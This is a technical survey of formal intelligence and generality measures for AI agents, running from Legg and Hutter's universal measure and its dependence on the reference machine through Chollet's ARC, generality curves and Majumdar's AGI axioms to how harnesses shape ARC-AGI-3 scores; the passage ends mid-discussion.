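The minimum is slightly above 0 and the maximum is slightly below 1, because every universal prior gives some weight to a computable environment that always gives a reward of 1 and to another that always gives a reward of 0.

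For agents with a finite lifetime of m rounds, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies score equally. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. A new reference machine reads the first m bits of each program, one for each round, and flips the agent's action in every round whose bit is 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. Every environment therefore comes in 2^m versions of equal weight, one for each string of m bits. Whatever the agent does, every altered sequence of actions is equally likely, so its choices don't affect its expected reward. This is close to the reasoning behind the no-free-lunch theorems, although the prior is still universal and gives every environment positive weight. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and an agent with a longer lifetime would need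 a different machine.

We can't avoid weights by returning to dominance, because every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property over all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it. Suppose that policy B dominated policy A. Then there must be some history after which the two act differently and the later rewards still count. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one A would take, and 0 forever otherwise. A scores higher than B in this environment, so B doesn't dominate A. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

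Dominance therefore cannot rank any two agents over all computable environments. If their scores differ in any environment, each agent must beat the other in at least one, and a universal prior that gives enough weight to an environment where one agent wins will rank that agent higher. The environment in the proof is very simple, so many smaller classes of environments have the same problem.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

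The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant. In compression, a difference of 50 bits between machines hardly matters for a file of a billion bits.

Prediction has a similar guarantee. Ray Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence using a universal prior over the programs that might be generating it. On any computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. A bad choice of machine adds a limited number of mistakes, which become negligible in the long run. The predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the data eventually outweigh the prior.

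An agent's observations, however, depend on its actions. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration. Because later rewards count for less, the agent has to collect reward early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. If the prior makes an action look bad, the agent may never try it and so never collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

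Even for agents that explore, the theorem doesn't stop the measure from depending on the choice of machine. Adding a constant to K multiplies a weight by a constant, and later data can't reduce the effect because Υ is a fixed weighted sum. Suppose chess has 1% of the weight, and switching machines shortens the chess program by ten bits while leaving the others unchanged. Its weight grows by a factor of 1024, which gives it about 91% of the total, well above the 52% the chess engine needed to overtake the generalist.

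### Can anything rescue it?

The machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule them out. Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter simulation programs being more likely, and looked for the machines that turn up most often in the long run. This method doesn't pick out any machine, because no stable set of long-run probabilities exists.

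We could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard one can each simulate the other with a short program. This would rule out a prior that is dogmatic about a very complicated policy, because the standard machine needs a description of that policy to simulate the dogmatic one. It would be much less effective against a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, because that policy takes few bits to describe. The dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one when ε = 0.01. As Leike and Hutter point out, somebody also still has to choose the standard machine.

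One could also choose a machine for its resemblance to the real world. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a machine based on the programming language Lisp would favour environments with short descriptions in terms of lists, while one based on Prolog would favour those with short descriptions in terms of logical rules. A more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Hibbard recommends an ordinary numerical programming language, since numbers describe much of the physical world. These are sensible ways to build a test, but they select the tasks that people expect to matter.

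Improving the agent is more promising than looking for a perfect prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best available from the same position shrinks towards zero, whatever the prior. AIXI lacks this property. Leike proved a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. If the agent can always recover from mistakes, its average loss per round, compared with the best policy, also tends to zero.

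BayesExp has to explore actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, since the best available reward inside a trap may be close to zero. More importantly for comparing agents, exploration makes an agent less dependent on its prior but does not change the weights in Υ, so an agent that explores well can still score badly under a measure that puts most of its weight on environments where exploration is fatal.

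Legg and Veness also mention the option of letting agents train on sample environments before the test. They say that AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine, although the choice of machine would still matter for more limited agents.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine. This seems right, and it applies equally to Υ. The measure is well defined once someone has chosen a machine, and it may be very informative if the choice is good. Someone still has to choose tasks and weights, but the choice is less visible because they do it by choosing a programming language instead of listing tasks.

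### A test based on random programs

The theorems show what a malicious choice of machine could do. To find out what would happen with a simple machine that nobody had rigged, Legg and Veness built a computable approximation of Υ called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and generated programs at random. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so they didn't need to calculate K or apply weights afterwards. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs. Because they sampled programs instead of environments, every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest.

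In each round, the agent's action and a record of its earlier actions go onto the program's input tape. The program runs, and the first two symbols of its output are the reward and the observation. Legg and Veness made several changes to turn this into a usable test:

- They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round, since no general method can identify every program that will run forever. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.
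- They replaced the cap on total reward with a range of −100 to +100 per round and a fixed number of rounds, because they couldn't tell whether a random program would respect the cap.
- They added an instruction that produces a random symbol, so that not every environment would be deterministic.
- They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random then has an AIQ of zero.

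Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 samples per test for all but the slowest. With 100,000 rounds per program, the ranking matched their expectations. Random scored lowest, and Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations, scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest, and its score rose when it did more planning. Allowing it to learn larger models of its environment also helped at first, but the gains seemed to level off.

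MC-AIXI lost its lead when the agents had fewer rounds to learn, but the order of the others stayed the same. Its complex model takes longer to train, and Legg and Veness couldn't find settings that made it do equally well in short runs. Which agent scores highest therefore depends on the number of rounds, as it did with the explorer in the earlier example.

The results were otherwise qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness used 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, or raised the limit on computation. The test also went beyond trivial puzzles, because much of the weight fell on programs of 20 symbols or more. By about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

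This is decent evidence that an ordinary reference machine need not give absurd results, but much weaker evidence that different ordinary machines would give similar results, because every variation was still a version of BF. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, but are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. The agents were also general-purpose learners of roughly increasing sophistication, so many reasonable tests would probably have ranked them in a similar order. A harder test of the measure would compare agents with different strengths on machines that favour different kinds of structure.

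### Hibbard's alternatives

Hibbard would rather restrict the environments. He cites an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information. That would make it a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states and a table specifying what each action leads to in each state. He therefore proposed averaging over finite-state machines whose number of states lies between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit leaves only finitely many environments, so complex ones can have as much weight as simple ones, or more.

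But if all machines of the same size have equal weight and no state ever recurs, every agent earns the average of the possible rewards, and the no-free-lunch problem returns. Hibbard's revised version uses programs in an ordinary numerical language, again of limited length. This gives agents some regularities to learn, but it makes the choice of language important again.

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) abandons the weighted sum. Hibbard objects that Υ gives less credit for environments that are usually harder, and that it counts rewards from the first round, before the agent has had time to learn. In his alternative, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 in every round, and each can see the other's past choices. The predictor wins the round if the choices match; otherwise the evader wins. The agent plays the predictor, and it passes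 against an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

The evaders are grouped into levels, with more computing time allowed at each higher level. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. In the finite-state version, level m contains every evader with at most m states. A predictor can pass by simulating all of them, copying the choice of the first one on its list, and crossing off any whose simulated choice is wrong. Eventually the first one on the list is either the right evader or one that behaves the same way. Every finite-state agent fails at some level, because an evader with enough states can simulate the agent and evade it. If two agents reach the same level, the one that stops making mistakes sooner ranks higher.

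This deals with both complaints, since harder opponents count for more and early mistakes don't prevent an agent from passing. However, every task is now a version of the same guessing game. The levels in the computing-time version also require a way to compare how fast running times grow. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the idea of judging agents by the growth rates of their defeated opponents' running times from Hibbard's way of measuring growth, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. It also surveys other methods, which lead to different intelligence measures of the same type.

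## Measures that state their range of tasks openly

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the choice of tasks is hidden in the choice of a programming language. Other researchers state the tasks explicitly in their definitions, so that anyone who disagrees with the choice can see it and change it.

The three agents from the earlier example illustrate how these measures differ. The chess engine scores 1.0 at chess and 0 at translation and mazes. The generalist scores 0.4 at chess, 0.7 at translation and 0.6 at mazes, and the weaker generalist scores 0.1 lower on each.

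### Weighting goals as well as environments

Ben Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence, which he proposed in 2010, is a weighted sum like Legg and Hutter's, but the user supplies the weights. It also separates goals from environments, which Legg and Hutter had merged. In simplified form, the score of a policy π is

Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the policy can be expected to achieve the goal there. The same goal can matter a great deal in one environment and not at all in another.

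Suppose chess has a weight of 0.6 and the other two tasks 0.2 each. The board and rules stay the same, but half of the weight on chess now goes to winning and half to losing as quickly as possible. The engine can only play to win, so its total falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If the generalist is equally good at both goals, its total stays at 0.50, which is now higher than the engine's.

A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each achievement by the computing resources the agent used. If the generalist needs ten times as much computing as the engine, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the engine leads again with 0.30. However, plain division rewards low computing use too heavily. A program that guesses at random and scores 0.02 with a thousandth of the engine's computing would get 20, far more than either.

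### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that better weights are not enough, because a high score doesn't show how a system acquired its skill. Developers can raise a system's skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the response. With enough data it could play very well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

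Chollet's main example of skill that comes from extensive training rather than intelligence is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

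He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. The definition distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A training algorithm for games is a learning system in this sense, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and revises its program. The final program then faces new situations by itself. Leaving out some notation, each task contributes

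value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over all tasks in the scope. The calculation also averages over the different courses that training might take, which Chollet calls curricula. A curriculum that doesn't lead to the required skill contributes nothing.

Each task is weighted by its value, which Chollet calls subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. The values also put scores from different tasks on a common scale. Skill is the skill program's average score in new situations. The examiner can set a skill level that counts as solving the task, or use the highest level the system can reach.

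Priors are what the system already knows about the task before training. Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure them as the share of the solution's information that the untrained system already contains, so knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and specifying it takes only 300 bits given the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.7.

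Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each training step, added up and expressed as a fraction of the same 1,000 bits. Information counts as new until the system has absorbed it. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs 100, the other 90 steps count as experience only for the slow learner. Because the same information can count more than once, a slow learner's experience can exceed 1.

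Generalization difficulty measures how much the new situations differ from the training. It is the fraction of the solution left unexplained by the untrained system together with the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. (Chollet calls it the explained fraction, but his formula gives the unexplained one, as his argument requires.) For example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

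This seems to conflict with Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter used to justify their weights. Chollet replies that the shortest summary of the past leaves out whatever wasn't needed to describe it, and some of that may be useful later. He's right that this can happen, but his example can't show how often it does, since the short rule would have done better if the third label had been "false".

We can now score the earlier agents. The engine starts with a complete solution to chess, so its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0. It contributes nothing at chess, and it can't learn the other tasks, so its intelligence is 0 even if chess has all the weight. Suppose the generalist starts with 20% of the information it needs for each task, gets another 60% from training and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.4. If a score of 0.4 counts as solving a task and every task has a value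 of 1, each task contributes

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.2

A learner that reached the same skill with three times the experience would get 0.08. Priors lower the result both by increasing the denominator and by leaving less of the solution unexplained. A system that starts with 90% of the solution can have a ratio of at most about 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, before we multiply by skill.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula is incomputable and depends on the reference machine. For a task with a 100-bit solution, a difference of 50 bits between machines could change the priors by half. Chollet intends the formula mainly as a guide. In practice, he recommends comparing systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, and asking which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill. Strictly, this means the engine and the generalist can be compared only on tasks that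 both can learn. Chollet also mentions that one could measure efficiency in computing, time, energy or risk instead, each of which could produce a different ranking.

François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" rejects a universal scale of intelligence because even human intelligence is specialised. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat surface, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same, but only the first resembles the navigation that human brains evolved to do.

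### Capability and generality

An average mixes together how far an agent's abilities reach and how evenly they extend over different tasks. We can separate these if we know how difficult each problem is. Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on problems of difficulty h. A graph of ψ is called an agent characteristic curve, and it usually falls as problems get harder. Capability C, spread S and generality G are then

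C = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − C²

G = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve. An agent that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality, however low that level is. If the agent fails some easy problems and solves some hard ones, its spread increases and its generality falls.

Suppose the difficulty of chess, translation and maze problems ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The generalist solves chess problems up to difficulty 4, translation problems up to 7 and mazes up to 6, which matches its earlier scores. The engine solves all the chess problems and nothing else. When each kind of problem has a single cut-off like this, capability is the weighted average of the cut-offs and spread is their standard deviation:

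| Agent | Capability, equal weights | Capability, chess at 0.6 | Generality, equal weights | Generality, chess at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3.33 | 6.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Generalist | 5.67 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weaker generalist | 4.67 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The two generalists are equally general, although one is more capable. Giving chess more weight makes the engine the most capable agent but hardly affects generality. Generality still depends on the weights, because if chess had all the weight, each agent would have only one cut-off and all three would be perfectly general.

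The choice of difficulty function is at least as important as the weights. Suppose we cube every difficulty, so that 4 becomes 64 and 10 becomes 1,000. The problems stay in the same order of difficulty, but with equal weights, the engine's capability is now 333 and the generalist's is 208, because the hardest problems now count for far more.

Reasonable difficulty functions can also give different results for real systems. One example involves 419 programs that classify iris flowers into three species from the sizes of their petals and sepals. If a flower's difficulty is the number of its ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species, the most capable program is a neural network. If difficulty is instead the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most capable program is a linear discriminant, which is much simpler. The most general program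 also changes with the definition of difficulty.

Some researchers rate a problem's difficulty by the results of other agents, so a problem is easy if most of them solve it. The outcome then depends on which other agents took the test. If most of those agents were chess engines, difficult chess problems would count as easy.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They point out that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and that tests of it are poor guides to what users want. For example, a language model that scores higher on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test general intelligence, doesn't necessarily score higher on LMArena, which measures human preferences.

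They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real underlying capacity explains success. In their view, evaluation needs only the first.

Dhar and colleagues give two definitions of generality, the first of which is the average score over a task distribution. By that definition, the chess engine is more general than the generalist when chess has a weight of 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word. They go on to argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail on problems of very different difficulty.

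Their second definition therefore uses the agent characteristic curve. They again define generality as 1/S, but with a different formula for spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the problems the agent solves. They credit this approach to the earlier work on capability and generality, but the new formula behaves differently. If one agent solves everything up to difficulty 6 and another solves everything up to difficulty 1, both are perfectly general under the original formula. Under the new one, the first has a generality of 0.24 and the second 3.46, because the problems the first solves vary more in difficulty. An agent can therefore get a higher score because it fails at harder problems. The original formula avoids this problem, and their case against relying on intelligence does not depend on the new one.

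### A definition of AGI relative to a distribution

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system roughly as versatile as a person. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling an agent an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. He lists nine axioms that the agent must satisfy relative to these choices.

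The breadth axiom requires the agent to score at least θ on tasks that carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. Let θ be 0.4 and δ be 0.1. The generalist passes whatever the weights are, since it scores at least 0.4 on all three tasks. The engine passes only if chess has at least 90% of the weight.

Four more axioms complete the core of the definition:

- Adaptivity: the agent becomes competent at a newly drawn task after limited practice.
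- Transfer: practice on some tasks from the distribution raises its average on fresh ones.
- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in the resources it needs.
- Robustness: changes such as rewording or noise rarely reduce its score by much.

The remaining axioms require the agent to pursue goals from high-level descriptions, perform better with tools than without them, report accurate confidence levels and respect constraints. Because all nine axioms are compulsory, an agent that already had a perfect score without tools would, oddly, not qualify as an AGI, since it could not improve with them.

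Majumdar proves that an agent can meet the definition under one distribution and fail it under another. He also shows that, for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average across all weightings equals its score on its worst task. This minimum is 0 for the engine, 0.4 for the generalist and 0.3 for the weaker generalist. He concludes that no claim to AGI can rest on exceeding a fixed average under every distribution. But his result doesn't rule out such a claim for a particular set of tasks, since the generalist averages at least 0.4 on these three under any weighting.

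Majumdar's fragility theorem is about small changes to the distribution of tasks. If an agent fails a task, as the generalist does with poker, where it scores 0.2, we can move a little weight from the other tasks to that one. The size of the change is the largest difference between the weights that the old and new distributions give to any set of tasks. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can make an agent lose its status as an AGI, but his proof assumes a change larger than δ. With δ at 0.1, the generalist still passes when poker has 5% of the weight, and it fails only above 10%. An agent's fragility depends on how close it already is to that limit. If it already failed tasks with 9% of the weight, a shift of a little over 1% would be enough to make it lose its status.

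His theorem about robustness has a similar gap. According to the theorem, an agent violates the robustness axiom if some permitted change causes a large loss on any tasks with positive weight. That holds only if the axiom allows no failures. If it allows failures on tasks with 10% of the total weight, an agent can lose badly on tasks with 5% and still satisfy the axiom.

The undecidability result relies on Rice's theorem, which says that if a property depends only on how programs behave, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and that a computer can simulate their interaction. Since his definition of an AGI depends only on behaviour, he concludes that no procedure can correctly certify for every agent whether it is an AGI. He adds that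 an agent therefore can't reliably certify itself or its improved successors.

However, Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a sufficiently powerful computer could run the agent on all of them and calculate the results. With infinitely many tasks, it could run enough of them to cover, say, 99.9% of the weight, which would settle all but the close cases. This might take far longer than anyone could wait, but that wouldn't make the problem undecidable. Even where Rice's theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still prove things about particular programs.

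Majumdar's central claim holds despite these objections. Whether an agent passes the breadth axiom depends on the distribution, as the engine shows, so a claim that omits the distribution is incomplete.

### The "one more task" objection

Barack and Jaegle object that a weighted suite of tasks only defines another specific task. This is formally correct, because any weighted suite, like Legg and Hutter's sum, is equivalent to a single game that begins by drawing a task at random. A high average could therefore reflect skill at one complicated game.

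A developer could exploit this by combining a perfect chess engine, a perfect translator and a perfect maze-solver, with a few lines of code to recognise the kind of problem. This bundle scores 1.0 on all three tasks, so it beats the generalist however the tasks are weighted. It has a capability of 10 and infinite generality. Goertzel's basic measure also ranks it first if each environment has only the goal that its specialist was built for. Yet the bundle can't do anything that its three parts couldn't do separately.

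Two of the proposals distinguish the bundle from a learner. The bundle scores 0 on Chollet's measure, for the same reason the engine does. It would also fail Majumdar's transfer axiom, which he says he included to exclude collections of unrelated skills, because it doesn't improve with practice. But Barack and Jaegle could say that learning tasks from a stated distribution is also a specific task.

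The best reply is that some tasks can't be done well by preparing for a list. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely tasks, and the developer has added perfect programs for 100 of them to the bundle. The generalist averages 0.57 on those 100 and on the full 10,000. If the examiner tests only the 100 prepared tasks, the bundle scores 1.00 and the generalist 0.57. If the examiner draws fresh tasks from the full 10,000, the bundle's expected score falls to 0.01 and the generalist's stays at 0.57. Each test is a single game in Barack and Jaegle's sense, but a high score on the second is evidence of an ability that the bundle lacks.

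Chollet similarly says that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. He requires those tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers could solve them in advance and program in the answers, and the result would be evidence of their own intelligence.

He designed ARC to meet this requirement. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC has 400 puzzles for training and 600 for evaluation, and 200 of the evaluation puzzles are private so that nobody can prepare for them individually. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which psychologists think people have from birth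 or soon after.

Testing on samples also lets evaluators estimate how reliable a score is. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a model on n independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √n compared with one task. If a system can solve half of all puzzles of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 200 would typically fall within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate. Adding more examples of the same puzzles would not replace a larger sample of puzzles, because the main uncertainty is how the system would do on puzzles outside the sample.

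Even when the tasks are secret, developers who know how the examiner generates them can generate as many practice tasks as they like and reach high skill through practice alone, as Chollet describes. He therefore advises against tasks for which people can produce new data at will. The tasks must also have something in common. If all 10,000 were unrelated, experience with some wouldn't help with the others, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, and nobody could do well on new ones except by luck.

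A thought experiment in *On the Measure of a Model* shows how easily one can confuse testing on a longer list of tasks with testing on an unseen task. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. Another aims for generality and optimises a robot for all three sports, and it succeeds at all of them. Testing whether this robot is general in a stronger sense would require a sport that neither the robot nor its engineer had prepared for.

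Even then, the result would apply only to sports roughly like those the examiner might have chosen. A robot that quickly learned tennis and hockey might still be hopeless at chess. Barack and Jaegle can fairly insist on this limit, and Chollet and Majumdar would agree.

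## How fixed input and output channels limit a comparison

Every measure discussed so far requires that each agent can attempt each task. The chess engine's scores of 0 at translation and mazes are meaningful only if it received the text or the maze in some form and could send back an answer. An engine that accepts only chess positions has no score at mazes, rather than a score of 0.

The same thing follows from Legg and Hutter's definitions. An environment accepts only certain actions and returns only certain observations, so each interface has its own collection of environments, and Υ is a sum over one of these collections. If an agent with two buttons scores 0.4 and an agent with a hundred buttons scores 0.3, the scores don't show that the first agent is more intelligent, because they are sums over different environments.

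The word "task" can mean either a game or an environment. The game of chess exists whatever buttons a machine has, but "chess played by sending one of 4,096 symbols and receiving the opponent's reply" is an environment that depends on those buttons. People who compare agents usually mean the game, while the formal measures apply only to environments. With this distinction, the dependence of tasks on hardware seems less odd than Wyeth's commenter found it.

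We could compare both agents on one measure by listing every action that either can send and treating the two-button agent as one that never uses the other 98. This gives a ranking, but it counts a missing button as a lack of intelligence, because a policy that can't send the winning action gets the same score as one that can send it but fails to find it.

### Counting policies

The number of possible policies depends on the size of the channels. Suppose a game lasts three turns. In each turn, the agent receives one of two observations and then chooses one of two actions, and any reward comes at the end. A deterministic policy has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. There are 2 such sequences in the first turn, 4 by the second and 8 by the third, which makes 14. The agent's earlier actions don't add to the count, because the policy already determines them. With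 two possible actions for each of the 14 sequences, there are 2¹⁴ possible deterministic policies.

With four observations instead of two, the table needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 entries. The number of environments also grows. Ignoring rewards, a deterministic environment has 7 entries: one for the first observation, one for the second observation after each of 2 possible actions, and one for the third after each of 4 possible pairs of actions.

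| | Two observations | Four observations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic environments | 2⁷ = 128 | 4⁷ = 16,384 |
| Entries in a policy's table | 14 | 84 |
| Deterministic policies | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵ |

A machine with 14 bits of memory for its policy can hold any table for the first game but not a complete table for the second. Fourteen bits have only 2¹⁴ possible settings, so whatever code the machine uses, it can carry out at most one in 2⁷⁰ of the policies for the second game, or about one in 10²¹. Some of those may be very good. For example, "press the first button whenever the last two observations were the same" is a short rule that needs no table. Still, the best policy for the second game may not fit in the same 14 bits.

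The gap widens quickly in longer games. Over ten turns, a complete table has 2,046 entries with two possible observations per turn and 1,398,100 with four. This fits the commenter's condition on Wyeth's claim, that the computing budget must not be tiny relative to the size of the channels. Finding the program that does best within a given budget is a separate problem.

### Narrow channels and clocks

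A narrow output channel doesn't necessarily put a task out of reach. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 6 bits are enough to name one, and 12 bits name the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. An agent with two buttons can therefore specify a move in 12 turns, provided that something collects the presses and moves the piece. (When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, choosing its replacement takes up to 2 more bits.)

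An agent with two buttons needs 12 presses to enter a chess move. If each press takes a second, an agent with five minutes on its clock can make 25 moves before it loses on time, even if it thinks instantly. An agent with a button for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares could make 300. Without a clock, the two agents would do equally well, unless the examiner discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per press. A reward of 1 that is one chess move away would then count as 0.95 for the agent with 4,096 buttons and 0.54 for the agent with two.

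Input channels work in the same way. The opponent's last move takes 12 bits to send. The whole position takes 256, because each of the 64 squares needs 4 bits to show whether it is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. Sending only the moves is about 21 times faster, but the agent then has to remember where all the pieces are. An agent with a poor memory would be better off with the slower method.

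The agent can send moves faster if the device that collects its presses numbers the legal moves in each position. If there are 30 legal moves, 5 presses are enough to pick one. But the device then has to know the rules of chess, and the agent can no longer make an illegal move, even if it has never learned how bishops move.

### What would make an adapter neutral

The device that collects the presses is an adapter, which is anything placed between an agent and a task to translate one interface into another. Researchers who test language models usually call an adapter a harness. When interfaces don't match, a suitable adapter lets any agent with at least two actions and two observations attempt almost any task, but the adapter can also do part of the task for the agent.

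We can attach an adapter to the task, which gives a new environment that the agent attempts by itself. We can also attach it to the agent, which gives a new agent that attempts the original task. The score is the same in both cases:

V(agent, adapter + task) = V(agent + adapter, task)

The score alone doesn't show how much of the performance comes from the agent and how much from the adapter, and theories of agency differ on where to draw the boundary between them. In an extreme case, the adapter contains a chess engine and plays the engine's choice whenever the agent presses a button, so any agent that presses buttons scores as a grandmaster.

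A real adapter of this kind exists for ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles made up of small video games that players have to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, released this adapter, a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the harness to explain why the foundation will never include public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

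A neutral adapter would do none of the task for the agent. An adapter can be fixed in advance, simple, or the same for all agents and still favour some of them. It also seems reasonable to require each of these properties, since each requirement prevents a real abuse.

Fixing the adapter in advance prevents its designer from writing in the solutions, but not from writing in a strategy for tasks of the expected kind. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them, but on another game it scored 0.0% both times. Neither game was among the three, so the strategy happened to fit one new game and not the other. An adapter may also suit some agents badly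 because its designer fixed it before they existed.

Requiring adapters to be simple would rule out one that contains a large table of solutions. But a short program can search every continuation of a chess game if it has enough time, so we would have to limit the adapter's running time as well as its length. Even a very short adapter can delete the oldest part of an agent's record, which can stop the agent from learning at all. An adapter's length also depends on the programming language, as an environment's does.

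Using the same adapter for everyone seems the fairest of the three, and it works well for agents of similar design but badly for agents that differ a lot. For example, a picture of a chessboard suits a person with normal eyesight, while a long string of numbers suits most programs, so giving both the same format puts one of them at a disadvantage. An examiner who gives each a suitable format is no longer using the same adapter and needs some other reason to call the two formats equivalent.

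### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually good evidence of how much an adapter can matter. In each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on any of the 4,096 cells. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow players are not penalised. Each level's score is calculated by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions that affected the game, then squaring the result, up to a cap. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it gets 1%.

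People see the grid in colour and press buttons, but a language model receives and returns text, so even the most basic test needs an adapter. In ARC Prize's current software, the reply must contain the name of an available action, and a click also needs two coordinates from 0 to 63. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, it said that official scores would use no harness, which in practice meant that models would get a short prompt and no strategic help. The best model at the time scored 0.50%.

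OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official software lowered its models' scores. These models write private reasoning before they reply, and the software discarded it after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, the record could hold about 42 grids, while the sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions.

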